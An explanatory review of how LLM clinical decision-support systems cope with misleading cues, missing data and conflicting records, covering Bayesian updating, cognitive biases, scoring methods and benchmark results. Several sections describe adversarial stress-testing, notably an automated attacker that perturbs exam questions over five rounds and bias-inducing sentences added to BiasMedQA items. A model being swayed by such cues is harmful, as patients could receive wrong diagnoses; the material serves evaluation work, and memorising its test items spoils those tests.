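# How well AI clinical decision support withstands misleading, missing and conflicting information

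## What does it mean for a decision-support system to be misled?

A decision-support system is software that suggests a diagnosis, a test, a treatment or a level of urgency to a clinician or a patient. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s. The early ones calculated probabilities from lists of symptoms or followed rules that experts had written. The newest use a large language model (LLM, or simply "model"), a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and answers questions. An LLM takes a description of the patient in ordinary prose, and anything in it, right or wrong, can affect the answer.

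Researchers mostly test these systems with vignettes, short written patient cases that end in a question. A typical vignette might describe a 58-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath and a sharp pain when she breathes in. She had a knee replacement ten days ago. Her pulse is fast and her blood oxygen is low. The answer key lists pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung, as the correct answer. Every statement in this case is true, the important facts are all there, and nothing points strongly to another disease.

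In a real clinic, the information about a patient is seldom complete and consistent. A nurse may write down a first impression, the patient may misremember a date, a test result may not have come back, or two records may disagree. A system is misled when problems like these move its answer away from the one the sound evidence supports.

### Four kinds of disturbance

The same patient can illustrate each kind.

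- A misleading cue or framing draws attention to the wrong answer. Suppose the first line of her notes reads "known heart failure", a condition that also causes breathlessness. The line may be perfectly true. It deserves some weight, but a clot should stay high on the list.
- A false statement puts an error into the case. The referral letter states that she has had no recent operation. A system can catch this only if something else in the case, such as a healing scar on the knee, gives the error away.
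- Missing data leaves out something that the answer depends on. Nobody recorded the operation or measured her oxygen. The system should then ask for the missing item or abstain, which means declining to give an answer because the information does not support one.
- Conflicting evidence comes from sources that cannot all be right. She reports taking a blood thinner every day, and the pharmacy has no record of her collecting one. A good answer points out the conflict before relying on either source.

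Deliberate attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a document to take control of a system, are a separate subject that belongs to computer security.

### Robustness and reliability

A system is robust if its performance holds when the input changes in ways that should not matter, and reliable if it gives the same output each time it receives the same input. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) studied reliability in models that score written case summaries.

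A system can be reliable without being robust, and vice versa. For example, a model that answers "heart failure" every time it receives the notes with the misleading first line is reliable but not robust. Reliability also matters for measuring robustness, because many LLMs choose their words partly at random. If 8% of answers change when researchers run the same cases again, and 10% change after they add a cue, the cue explains very little of the change. The 8% is the noise floor, and a robustness score is hard to interpret without it.

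A robust system should still change its answer when the evidence warrants it. A program that answered "pulmonary embolism" for every breathless patient would pass any test that only added distracting sentences, but it would be useless because it would give the same answer even when a scan showed clear lung arteries. A fair test therefore needs some changes to the case that should not affect the answer and others that should, along with a standard for how much the answer should change.

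### How far a finding should move an estimate

Bayes' rule supplies that standard. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of people with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of people without the disease who have the finding. For a positive test, this equals the sensitivity (the share of sick people whom the test picks up) divided by one minus the specificity (the share of healthy people whom it clears). For a negative test, it is one minus the sensitivity, divided by the specificity. Clinicians can update a probability without arithmetic by using Fagan's nomogram, a chart from 1975. They draw a straight line from the starting probability through the likelihood ratio and read off the new probability,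 as *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) describes.

If a patient has a 1% probability of having a disease, the odds are 1 to 99. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies those odds by 10, giving 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. The finding is strong evidence, but the patient still probably does not have the disease.

Now suppose a system answers 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. To get there from odds of 1 to 99, the likelihood ratio would have to be 1.5 × 99, or about 149, so the system has given the finding roughly fifteen times its proper weight. The same calculation gives the likelihood ratio implied by any answer.

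| Answer after the finding (start 1%, true ratio 10) | Implied ratio | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 0.5 | wrong direction |
| 1% | 1 | finding ignored |
| 3% | about 3 | under-reaction |
| 9% | about 10 | in proportion |
| 60% | about 149 | over-reaction |

A system under-reacts to a detail when the implied ratio is closer to 1 than the true ratio is, and over-reacts when the implied ratio goes past the true ratio. An irrelevant detail has a true ratio of 1, so any movement in response to it is an over-reaction.

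People make large errors of this kind too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening, with a 1% base rate (the share of the screened group who have the disease), 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8, so only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. Physicians often give the sensitivity, 80%, as the probability of cancer after a positive result, but raising the probability from 1% to 80% would require a likelihood ratio of 396.

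A system can also be misled when it combines findings. Two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, have a combined ratio of 100 and raise the probability from 1% to about 50%. If the second finding only repeats the first in other words, its ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at the 9% reached after the first finding. A case that mentions the same symptom in the triage note, the history and the referral letter can lead a system to count it more than once.

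*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) tested how a model revises its risk estimates when intensive-care records change. The model estimated the risk that a patient would need a breathing machine within 24 hours, and the researchers then altered the breathing measurements while holding everything else fixed. Most of this work used Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Strongly worse measurements raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, and matching improvements lowered it by 26. Adding neutral information did not change it. The model nearly always revised its estimate in the right direction, but it responded more to worsening than to improvement.

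Arithmetic explains part of that gap. From a starting probability of 30%, a likelihood ratio of 10 adds 51 percentage points, while a ratio of one tenth subtracts 26. Zeng and Zhang allowed for this by dividing each change by the largest change possible in that direction. After this adjustment, the response to worsening was still stronger for moderate and strong evidence, but slightly weaker for subtle evidence.

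They also kept the measurements fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% moved the new answer by 26 points. Whether this counts as an error depends on where the estimate comes from. A careful colleague's estimate of 90% is evidence, since the colleague may have seen something that isn't in the chart. Here the experimenters chose the number without regard to the patient, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. The result shows how strongly an earlier estimate can influence a later one, which matters if a system receives its own earlier answers as input. It is weaker evidence about medical skill, because the model could barely tell the two groups of patients apart (0.545 on a scale where 0.5 is chance).

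### The named biases

The vocabulary for these errors comes from psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people estimate probabilities with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work well but lead to systematic errors called cognitive biases. Five of these biases come up repeatedly in research on diagnosis.

Base-rate neglect means judging a probability without accounting for the starting odds. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told that they described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group as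 in the second, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch contained nothing relevant, both groups put the probability at 50%.

Anchoring is a failure to move far enough from a starting value. In one experiment, researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives the example of a doctor who has just seen a rare brain inflammation and may suspect it in the next confused patient.

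*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) traces the other two, framing and confirmation bias, to a 1981 paper by Tversky and Kahneman and to the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, respectively. Framing means that the wording of the same facts changes the decision. The paper gives the example of choosing between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The second sounds better, but has a 17% mortality rate. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, or give more weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes.

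People sometimes under-react to evidence, which psychologists call "conservatism". In another problem that Tversky and Kahneman discuss, subjects used a sample of coloured balls to judge which of two mixtures an urn contained. The correct odds were 8 to 1 for one sample and 16 to 1 for another, but people's estimates were far less extreme. The same person can thus neglect a base rate in one problem and give the evidence too little weight in another.

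Medical researchers have used these ideas to explain diagnostic error. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making*, studied emergency patients who had heart failure and were short of breath, much like the woman with the misleading first line in her notes. When the triage note mentioned heart failure, physicians were less likely to test for a clot in the lung, or slower to do so. The chance of a test fell by a third, according to RT Magazine, yet clots turned up equally often within 30 days whether or not the note mentioned heart failure. This is some of the better evidence on the question because it comes from actual care.

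Much of the other evidence is weaker. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies of 6,810 physicians. Every study found at least one bias or personality trait that affected physicians, and the review linked biases to diagnostic inaccuracies in 36.5% to 77% of case scenarios. But the reviewers rated 12 of the 20 studies as low quality, and the frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8% in the three broadest studies. Such a wide range suggests that the figures depend heavily on how researchers wrote the cases and defined the bias.

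A random number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on an estimate is an error. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* treats this irrelevance as part of the original idea of anchoring, but the clinical examples are triage labels, early test results and other clinicians' impressions, which usually carry some information. The error is then giving them too much weight, which is harder to prove. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) argue in *Clarifying the muddle* that some biases even help in the right setting. A doctor who quickly recognises a textbook appendicitis is relying on its resemblance to a typical case, and is usually right. A decision-support system that ignored every suggestive detail would miss many correct answers.

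These names describe a pattern in a model's answers and do not imply a human thought process. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define bias in an LLM as a systematic, reproducible departure from an answer that researchers can compute. They measure it by running each case with and without the trigger.

### Why a high examination score does not measure this

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) write in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that multiple-choice examinations and short-answer questions still dominate the testing of medical LLMs. These questions usually present all the information at once, so markers have no earlier estimate to compare with a later one. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) instructs markers to enter "not applicable" for belief updating in this situation. An ordinary multiple-choice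 question also guarantees that one option is right and gives no credit for requesting another test.

A system may not even need to weigh much evidence to score well. *Counting Clues* (2025) introduced a simple program that ranks diagnoses by how often they occur alongside the case's clinical terms in large collections of text. The program could match an LLM on diagnosis questions. This does not prove that LLMs work the same way, but it shows that word associations can answer many such questions. A misleading cue works through the same associations, since "heart failure" in the notes is bound to occur often alongside heart failure as a diagnosis.

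*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) checked popular tests against real clinical data and found significant gaps in construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Jiang and colleagues report that a leading model's performance on exam questions only weakly predicted its performance on real cases, and that the ranking of models could reverse.

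The script concordance test comes closer to measuring updating. It gives a vignette and a possible diagnosis or plan, adds one new piece of information, and asks how much more or less likely this makes the diagnosis or plan, on a scale from −2 to +2. The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a 2025 preprint, Liam McCoy and colleagues gave four models 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.8%, o1-preview 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%, all markedly below their usual results on multiple-choice tests. The models did as well as medical students on several of the sets but worse than senior residents and attending physicians. A later version covered ten models, and the best scored 67.8%. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details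 as important about 90% of the time. They also chose the extreme ratings too often and the neutral one too rarely, which is over-reaction as defined above.

The answer key behind these scores is a panel's opinion, not a calculated probability. If the experts were too cautious, as the subjects in the urn problem were, some of the models' apparent over-reaction would be the panel's under-reaction. This doubt applies less to the 90% figure, because the right response to an irrelevant detail is no change. Other tests have also ranked o1-preview quite differently. Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, discusses a study in which it outperformed physicians on several reasoning tasks, and Jiang and colleagues count reasoning under uncertainty among its strengths. All the models named here have newer successors, which may well score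 higher on the script concordance test.

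## How is a robustness test built and scored?

A robustness test gives a system the same case twice, with one deliberate change in the second version. If the answers get systematically worse, the change is the likely cause. Most tests of misleading input use this paired design, but researchers run and score it in several ways, so a figure such as "25% of answers changed" can mean quite different things.

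### The paired design

Suppose researchers have a set of vignettes like the one about the woman with a clot in her lung, each with four possible diagnoses. They want to know whether mentioning another disease leads a model to the wrong diagnosis.

1. They choose cases with a firm answer key, meaning that one diagnosis is clearly the most probable. They also choose a lure in advance, the wrong answer that the change is meant to suggest. For this patient it is heart failure.
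2. They give the model the clean version, with nothing misleading in it, and record the answer.
3. They change one thing. Here they add the line "known heart failure" and leave every other word alone.
4. They ask clinicians whether the answer key still holds after the change.
5. They present both versions with the answer options in several different orders.
6. They run the same text again to see how often answers change by themselves.
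7. They compare the two versions case by case.

The lure, the wrong answer that the cue points to, has to be among the options in both versions of a question. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar kept the same four options with and without the cue. If the lure had appeared only in the version with the cue, both the cue and the options would have changed, and either could have explained a different answer.

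A robustness test is more useful if it also includes a change that should improve the answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) added one sentence after the options of each question, which supported a wrong option in some versions and the right one in others. When the sentence supported the right option, all three models tested (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4) chose that option more than 88% of the time, so they were clearly using the added text.

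The clinicians' check ensures that a misleading cue doesn't change the best answer. If "known heart failure" made heart failure the best answer, a model that switched to it would be right but marked wrong. Physicians working with Nadkarni and Omar revised or removed such cases. For MedMisBench, a large set of medical questions with misleading additions, *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) used 14 clinicians from seven countries.

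*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) applied a stricter check to edits that changed only a patient's gender or the tone of the writing. Clinicians judged both versions of each case, and the analysis kept only the cases where the majority verdict stayed the same. This removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question. Some of the changed verdicts were probably noise among the clinicians, but the figure shows that assuming an edit is harmless is risky. The analysis then recalculated the results for the unedited versions of the remaining cases, so that the effect of dropping cases would not be mistaken for an effect of the edit. The models still did worse after the edits, usually by nearly as much as before the cases were removed.

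Option order matters because many models favour certain positions. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B picked the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. If the lure always came first, this bias could be mistaken for an effect of the cue. The clean and changed versions should use the same set of orders, since shuffling can change answers. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read breast X-rays, shuffling the options cut one model's accuracy on one task by 24.8 percentage points.

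### Other ways to change a case

Adding a sentence is the simplest change. Researchers can also remove information, such as the mention of the woman's knee operation. The best response may then be to ask about recent surgery or to abstain, so the changed version needs its own answer key, and a different answer is not necessarily wrong.

Reordering is easier to score. The model receives the same triage note, referral letter and blood results in a different sequence. The facts are identical, so a systematic change in the answer is an error unless the order itself carried information, such as which note came last. When Huang and colleagues asked their three models to choose between two items, the choice depended on which item came first in 30% to 66% of comparisons.

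In a simulated conversation, a second program plays the patient and reveals facts when the tested model asks for them. This resembles a consultation more closely than a finished vignette does, but it weakens the paired design. Changing one sentence at the start can change which questions the model asks and which facts it receives, so the two versions soon differ in many ways. Researchers need several conversations per case, and they should record whether the crucial fact came up, because failing to ask about surgery is a different mistake from ignoring it once it has been disclosed.

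### Counting the changes

Suppose 200 cases pass the clinicians' check, and the model answers each version once. It gets 160 of the clean cases right. When the cue is added, 40 of those 160 answers become wrong, including 25 that switch to the lure. Another 10 answers change from wrong to right.

| | Right with cue | Wrong with cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 120 | 40 | 160 |
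| Wrong when clean | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Three measures come straight from this table and the count of lures.

- The accuracy drop is the fall in the share of correct answers. Here accuracy goes from 160/200, or 80%, to 130/200, or 65%, a drop of 15 percentage points.
- The flip rate is the share of correct clean answers that become wrong, 40/160 or 25%. Some papers call it the attack success rate.
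- The targeted flip rate is the share of correct clean answers that change to the lure, 25/160 or 15.6%.

In the other 15 flips, the model switched to a diagnosis that the cue did not suggest. These flips may come from chance or from a general disturbance of the model's answers, so the targeted rate is better evidence that the cue worked as designed.

Both flip rates exclude cases the model initially got wrong. This separates being misled from not knowing the answer, but it makes models harder to compare. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave three models the same 8,627 questions, and the models answered between 4,088 and 6,735 of the clean versions correctly. Each model's flip rate therefore covers a different set of questions, and the stronger models' sets probably include harder ones.

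Definitions of a flip also vary. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts every changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano had nearly the same flip rate by this definition, about 19.5%, but their accuracy fell by 6 and 8 points respectively. If 10 of the 30 cases that stayed wrong in the 200-case example had changed to a different wrong answer, this definition would give 60 flips, or 30%, rather than the 25% above.

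McNemar's test shows whether the flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. It uses only the cases whose correctness changed:

(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 900 / 50 = 18

If the cue had no tendency to help or harm, each of the 50 changed cases would be equally likely to have changed for the better or for the worse. A statistic above 3.84 would then occur less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 18 about once in 40,000 tries. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) uses the same test to check whether a group of clinicians or models still agrees unanimously after an edit.

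If the cue turns 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy stays at 80% and McNemar's statistic is zero, but the flip rate is 12.5%. Twenty patients who would have received the right diagnosis now receive a wrong one. This could happen if the same line misled the model about some patients but helped it with others, as "known heart failure" might in a mixed group of breathless people. The mammography study found a similar near-cancellation for one model on one task, with many flips in both directions but a net change in accuracy of only 1.8 points. Reporting the number of flips in each direction keeps such changes from being missed.

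Even the flip rate misses changes that are too small to alter a model's answer. For example, the model's probability for the right diagnosis might fall from 95% to 85% without changing its choice. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that measures based on these probabilities detected moderate effects far more reliably than flip rates did. However, the probabilities are not available from many commercial models, and the method does not suit long written answers.

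### Separating the cue from noise

Suppose the researchers rerun the 160 correctly answered clean cases without changing anything, and 8 answers become wrong. The noise floor is 8/160, or 5%. Subtracting these 8 flips from the 40 seen with the cue leaves 32, or 20%, as a rough estimate of what the cue added.

Random variation between runs always pushes the flip rate upwards. The 160 cases include some that the model got right by luck, and it gets some of those wrong on a second run. The accuracy drop does not have this bias, because about as many answers that were wrong by bad luck become right.

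A model's answers can vary considerably between runs even when the question stays the same. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured this noise for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model, on 444 questions that it had first answered correctly. When it answered them again without any cue, 20.5% of its answers were wrong and 5.2% matched the option later used as the lure. With a fabricated claim added, 73.9% were wrong and 69.4% matched the lure. The rate of answers matching the lure is less affected by noise because random errors spread over several wrong options.

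Subtracting the noise works reasonably well when the noise is 5%, but poorly when it is 20%. In these results, subtraction leaves 53.4% for all flips and 64.2% for flips to the lure, even though flips to the lure are a subset of all flips. The likely reason is that the claim also led the model to choose the lure in cases where it would otherwise have switched to another wrong option.

Many researchers reduce noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Repeat runs then mostly agree, but this can hide uncertainty. A case the model would get right 55% of the time at a normal temperature may look as secure as one it would always get right, even though almost any edit could change the answer.

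Yang and colleagues argue that comparing an edit's effect with the variation between repeat runs is too weak a test, and that researchers should also compare it with the effect of a harmless edit of about the same size. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 examination vignettes, 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed, but rewording a sentence changed 14.1%, so the gender edit had little effect beyond that of rewording. They then reanalysed a set of triage questions with two Llama 3.1 models. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, answers changed more than they did between repeat runs, but in 12 of those 14 they did not clearly change more than they did after rewording.

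The size of the harmless edit can affect how many answers flip. On one triage question, the smaller Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. So in the 200-case example, a fair control would be another short line, such as "attended with her sister". If that line flipped 14 of the 160 correct answers, only 26 of the 40 flips, or 16% of the correct answers, would be beyond what any short addition causes.

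A control edit can also be too strict, because rewording a medical case sometimes changes its meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect. To check that their method could still detect an obvious effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after rewording.

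### Comparing models with clinicians

A cue that misleads a model may mislead people too. A difference-in-differences compares how much the cue changes the accuracy of each group on the same cases. Suppose the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 65% when the cue is present, and clinicians' accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. The model loses 15 points and the clinicians lose 5, so the difference-in-differences is 10 points. Comparing only the scores with the cue would give a gap of 15 points, which overstates the model's extra susceptibility because the clinicians were already 5 points ahead on the clean cases.

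Which of two groups shows the larger drop in accuracy can depend on the scale. If one group's accuracy falls from 50% to 40% and another's from 95% to 90%, the first loses more percentage points, 10 against 5. But the odds of a correct answer fall by a third in the first group, from 1 to 0.67, and by more than half in the second, from 19 to 9. Researchers should state which scale they use, especially when one group starts near 100%.

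### Why a thousand answers may not be a thousand pieces of evidence

Suppose the researchers use four option orders and three runs per order. Each version of the 200 cases then yields 2,400 answers, 12 per case. If the woman's case is easy, the model may get all 12 right, and the other 11 add little information to the first. Ordinary formulas for statistical error treat every answer as independent, so they make the results look more certain than they are.

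With 12 answers per case and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same case, the standard correction reduces 2,400 answers to an effective number of 2,400 divided by 1 + 11 × 0.5, or about 370. The margin of error is then about two and a half times what the ordinary formula gives. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, reports that the corrected error can be more than three times the usual figure, citing *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

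One remedy is to resample whole cases. A computer draws 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers to each case together, then recalculates the flip rate. It repeats this process perhaps a thousand times, and the spread of the results gives the margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach for different wordings of one question. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that interpret medical images, uses a related method to compare two models. For each question, it randomly decides whether to swap the two models' results, and it repeats this 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

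Even with one answer per case, a test of 200 cases leaves considerable uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval around the flip rate of 40/160 (25%) runs from about 19% to 32%, which is wide for deciding whether to approve a system.

A mixed-effects model offers another remedy. It is a statistical regression, unrelated to language models, that gives each case and each answerer a separate adjustment. Nadkarni and Omar used one to compare clinicians with LLMs. In words, their equation is:

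log-odds of choosing the lure = starting level + group (clinician or LLM) + cue + extra effect of the cue on LLMs + adjustment for the case + adjustment for the answerer

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which effects can be added. The case adjustment accounts for lures that tempt everyone, and the answerer adjustment accounts for people or LLMs that choose lures more often than others. The regression treats both adjustments as random draws from a wider population, so 12 answers to one easy case no longer count as 12 separate pieces of evidence. The "extra effect" term is the difference-in-differences on the log-odds scale.

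This equation lets cases differ in difficulty, but it still makes the strong assumption that the cue moves every case in a group by the same amount. In reality some cues are much stronger than others, so the true uncertainty about new cases is probably larger than the regression's estimate. Adding a term that lets the cue's effect vary from case to case would capture some of the missing uncertainty.

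### Grading written answers

Multiple-choice answers can be scored automatically, but a written answer needs a grader, who might have to decide whether "consider CT angiography to exclude a clot" counts as suspecting pulmonary embolism. Clinicians are the natural graders, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another LLM and check a sample of its decisions against clinicians' grades.

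The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each pass 90% of answers would agree 82% of the time even if they graded at random. Agreement of 95% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, with a kappa of 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to decide whether answers met criteria written by physicians. Two physicians graded 197 of the same answers, with a kappa of 0.897 between them, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4.1 matched the final verdict in 189 of the 197 cases (95.9%). Claude models, which come from a different company, also agreed closely with GPT-4.1 (kappa 0.844), so it is unlikely that the grades merely reflected a preference for answers from models made by GPT-4.1's developer.

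Even a grader this accurate can affect a flip rate. If it wrongly fails 4% of good answers, it will create about 6 false flips among 160 correct answers, nearly as many as the 8 in the noise floor. If the same grader scores the repeat runs, the noise floor will include these errors. This doesn't help if the cue also misleads the grader, so grading against a fixed answer key or a specific criterion is safer.

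### Fixed questions and adaptive tests

A fixed set of questions allows a fair comparison because every model is tested on the same changes. But the questions may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then rise even though they handle misleading input no better. Adaptive tests avoid this by generating new changes for each model until it fails or the attempts run out.

Pan and colleagues built the best-known medical example, the Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic (DAS) framework. They applied it to 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and added a sixteenth, o3-mini, for the multiple-choice part. All date from June 2025 or earlier. For each model, they took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing examinations, that the model had answered correctly. An attacking program built on o3 then chose from six tools:

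- replacing the correct option with "None of the options are correct"
- reversing the question, for example to ask which treatments are not the best
- adding more wrong options
- inserting irrelevant sentences
- inserting sentences that invoke a cognitive bias, such as a colleague's preference for the wrong answer
- changing a measurement to a physically impossible value, which the model must report

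The attacker had up to five rounds. It saw the model's earlier answers, could combine tools, and stopped at the first wrong answer. The models gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The rate was 86.7% for proprietary models, 98% for models with downloadable weights, and 69% for o4-mini, the most resistant model. The final version, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Health*), gives the same 94% figure.

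The researchers also tested the six strongest models on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians. The attacker made only one change per case, aimed at a criterion the model had met. On average, 76% of the answers then failed that criterion.

The 94% for the DAS models and the 25% in the 200-case example do not show that the DAS models are almost four times as easy to mislead, because the number of attempts alone can produce such a gap. If each attempt has a 25% chance of causing an error and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one error in five attempts is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The same model could therefore score 25% on a single-cue test and 76% on an adaptive one. Similarly, a noise floor of 5% would produce a failure in about 23% of cases over five attempts. These figures only illustrate the effect, since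 real attempts are not independent: some cases are harder than others, and the DAS attacker learns from earlier rounds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, that many comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities.

The DAS tools also change the task. A reversed question may have several correct options, and missing one of them counts as a failure. Reversal caused the most failures, at an average rate of 60%, but Pan and colleagues class it as clinically implausible. Every altered question also included an instruction that more than one option could be correct. That instruction alone cut the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 by more than 35%. Many of their failures may therefore be unrelated to misleading information.

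Some of the altered questions are faulty. Physicians who checked samples judged 96% of the reversed questions valid, 97% of those with impossible values, and 86% of those with extra options. A sensible answer to a faulty question may not match the key, so a search that stops at the first wrong answer will tend to stop there. Faulty questions are therefore probably more common among the recorded failures than in the samples.

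In a separate test of cognitive bias, the attacker saw the model's first answer to a clinical scenario and added one sentence hinting at a different answer, which might mention a recent difficult case or a senior doctor's preference. The models changed their answers 81% of the time. This figure measures something different from the earlier ones because Pan and colleagues compared each answer with the model's first answer, not an answer key. A change from a wrong answer to a right one would therefore count as a failure. Many of the scenarios also deliberately left out details and had no agreed correct answer, so changing an answer after a hint from a senior colleague could be reasonable.

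Reporting an adaptive test's results by round shows how many rounds of attack it took to make each model fail, which a final failure rate alone does not. Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3 often failed at the first attack. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely did, and usually gave a wrong answer only after the attacker had changed tactics or combined several tools.

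## Do cues that bias clinicians also bias models?

Researchers usually test whether medical LLMs share doctors' biases by taking a medical question and adding a sentence meant to trigger one of those biases. Most of these studies did not have doctors answer the same questions, so they cannot compare the models with doctors.

### Seven sentences added to examination questions

*Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, February 2024) describes BiasMedQA, an early test of this kind that uses 1,273 licensing-examination questions from MedQA. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote one sentence for each of seven biases and added one to the end of the question, with a wrong answer filled in. In the recency version, for example, the model is told that it recently diagnosed a similar patient with the wrong disease. They based the sentences on experiments in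 which doctors had become less accurate, but no doctors answered the BiasMedQA questions. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 70B-chat and PMC Llama 13B (a small model trained on medical papers) all lost accuracy when a sentence favoring a wrong answer was added to the questions. GPT-4 was the most accurate on the clean questions, at 72.7%, and one of the two most resistant to the added sentences. Its accuracy fell to 62.7% when the sentence described the wrong answer as the most frequent diagnosis, but barely changed when it was told that it had initially been confident of the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 fell from 49.7% to 23.9%, roughly the level of guessing, when told that most of its colleagues believed the wrong answer. All six models are now several generations old.

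*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight newer models on the same questions, and the table shows results for four of them. The first row gives accuracy on the clean questions, and the other rows give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each sentence is added.

| Bias | Content of the added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
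| None | (clean version) | 86.3% | 87.5% | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| Recency | you recently gave a similar patient this diagnosis | −4.2 | −5.0 | −1.7 | −10.0 |
| Confirmation | you are initially confident of this answer | −4.9 | −3.1 | −3.2 | −10.5 |
| Frequency | doctors most often make this diagnosis | −4.5 | −9.2 | −3.4 | −25.1 |
| Status quo | your hospital has used this for ten years | −3.0 | −9.8 | −2.3 | −13.3 |
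| Self-diagnosis | the patient is convinced of this answer | −3.6 | −4.1 | −0.4 | −12.0 |
| False consensus | most of your colleagues believe this answer | −5.3 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −19.9 |
| Cultural | herbal remedies for this are common in the patient's culture | −4.6 | −7.0 | −2.2 | −10.1 |
| Average | | −4.3 | −6.1 | −1.9 | −14.4 |

The models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their results varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 lost a third of its correct answers with the frequency sentence, while o4-mini lost less than 4%. The claim about colleagues, which lowered accuracy the most in 2024, lowered o4-mini's score by about two questions out of 1,273, which could easily be noise.

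The other four models, GPT-4.1-mini and three small Llama models, lost 4.3 to 5.9 points on average. The smallest Llama's loss is not very informative because it answered only 24% of the clean questions correctly, so it had few right answers to lose.

Mekky and colleagues suggest that o4-mini did well because it works through a problem before answering. That is plausible, but it was the only reasoning model of the eight and also had the most medical knowledge, which could also explain the result. MedQA has been public for years, so some of the models may have been trained on its questions.

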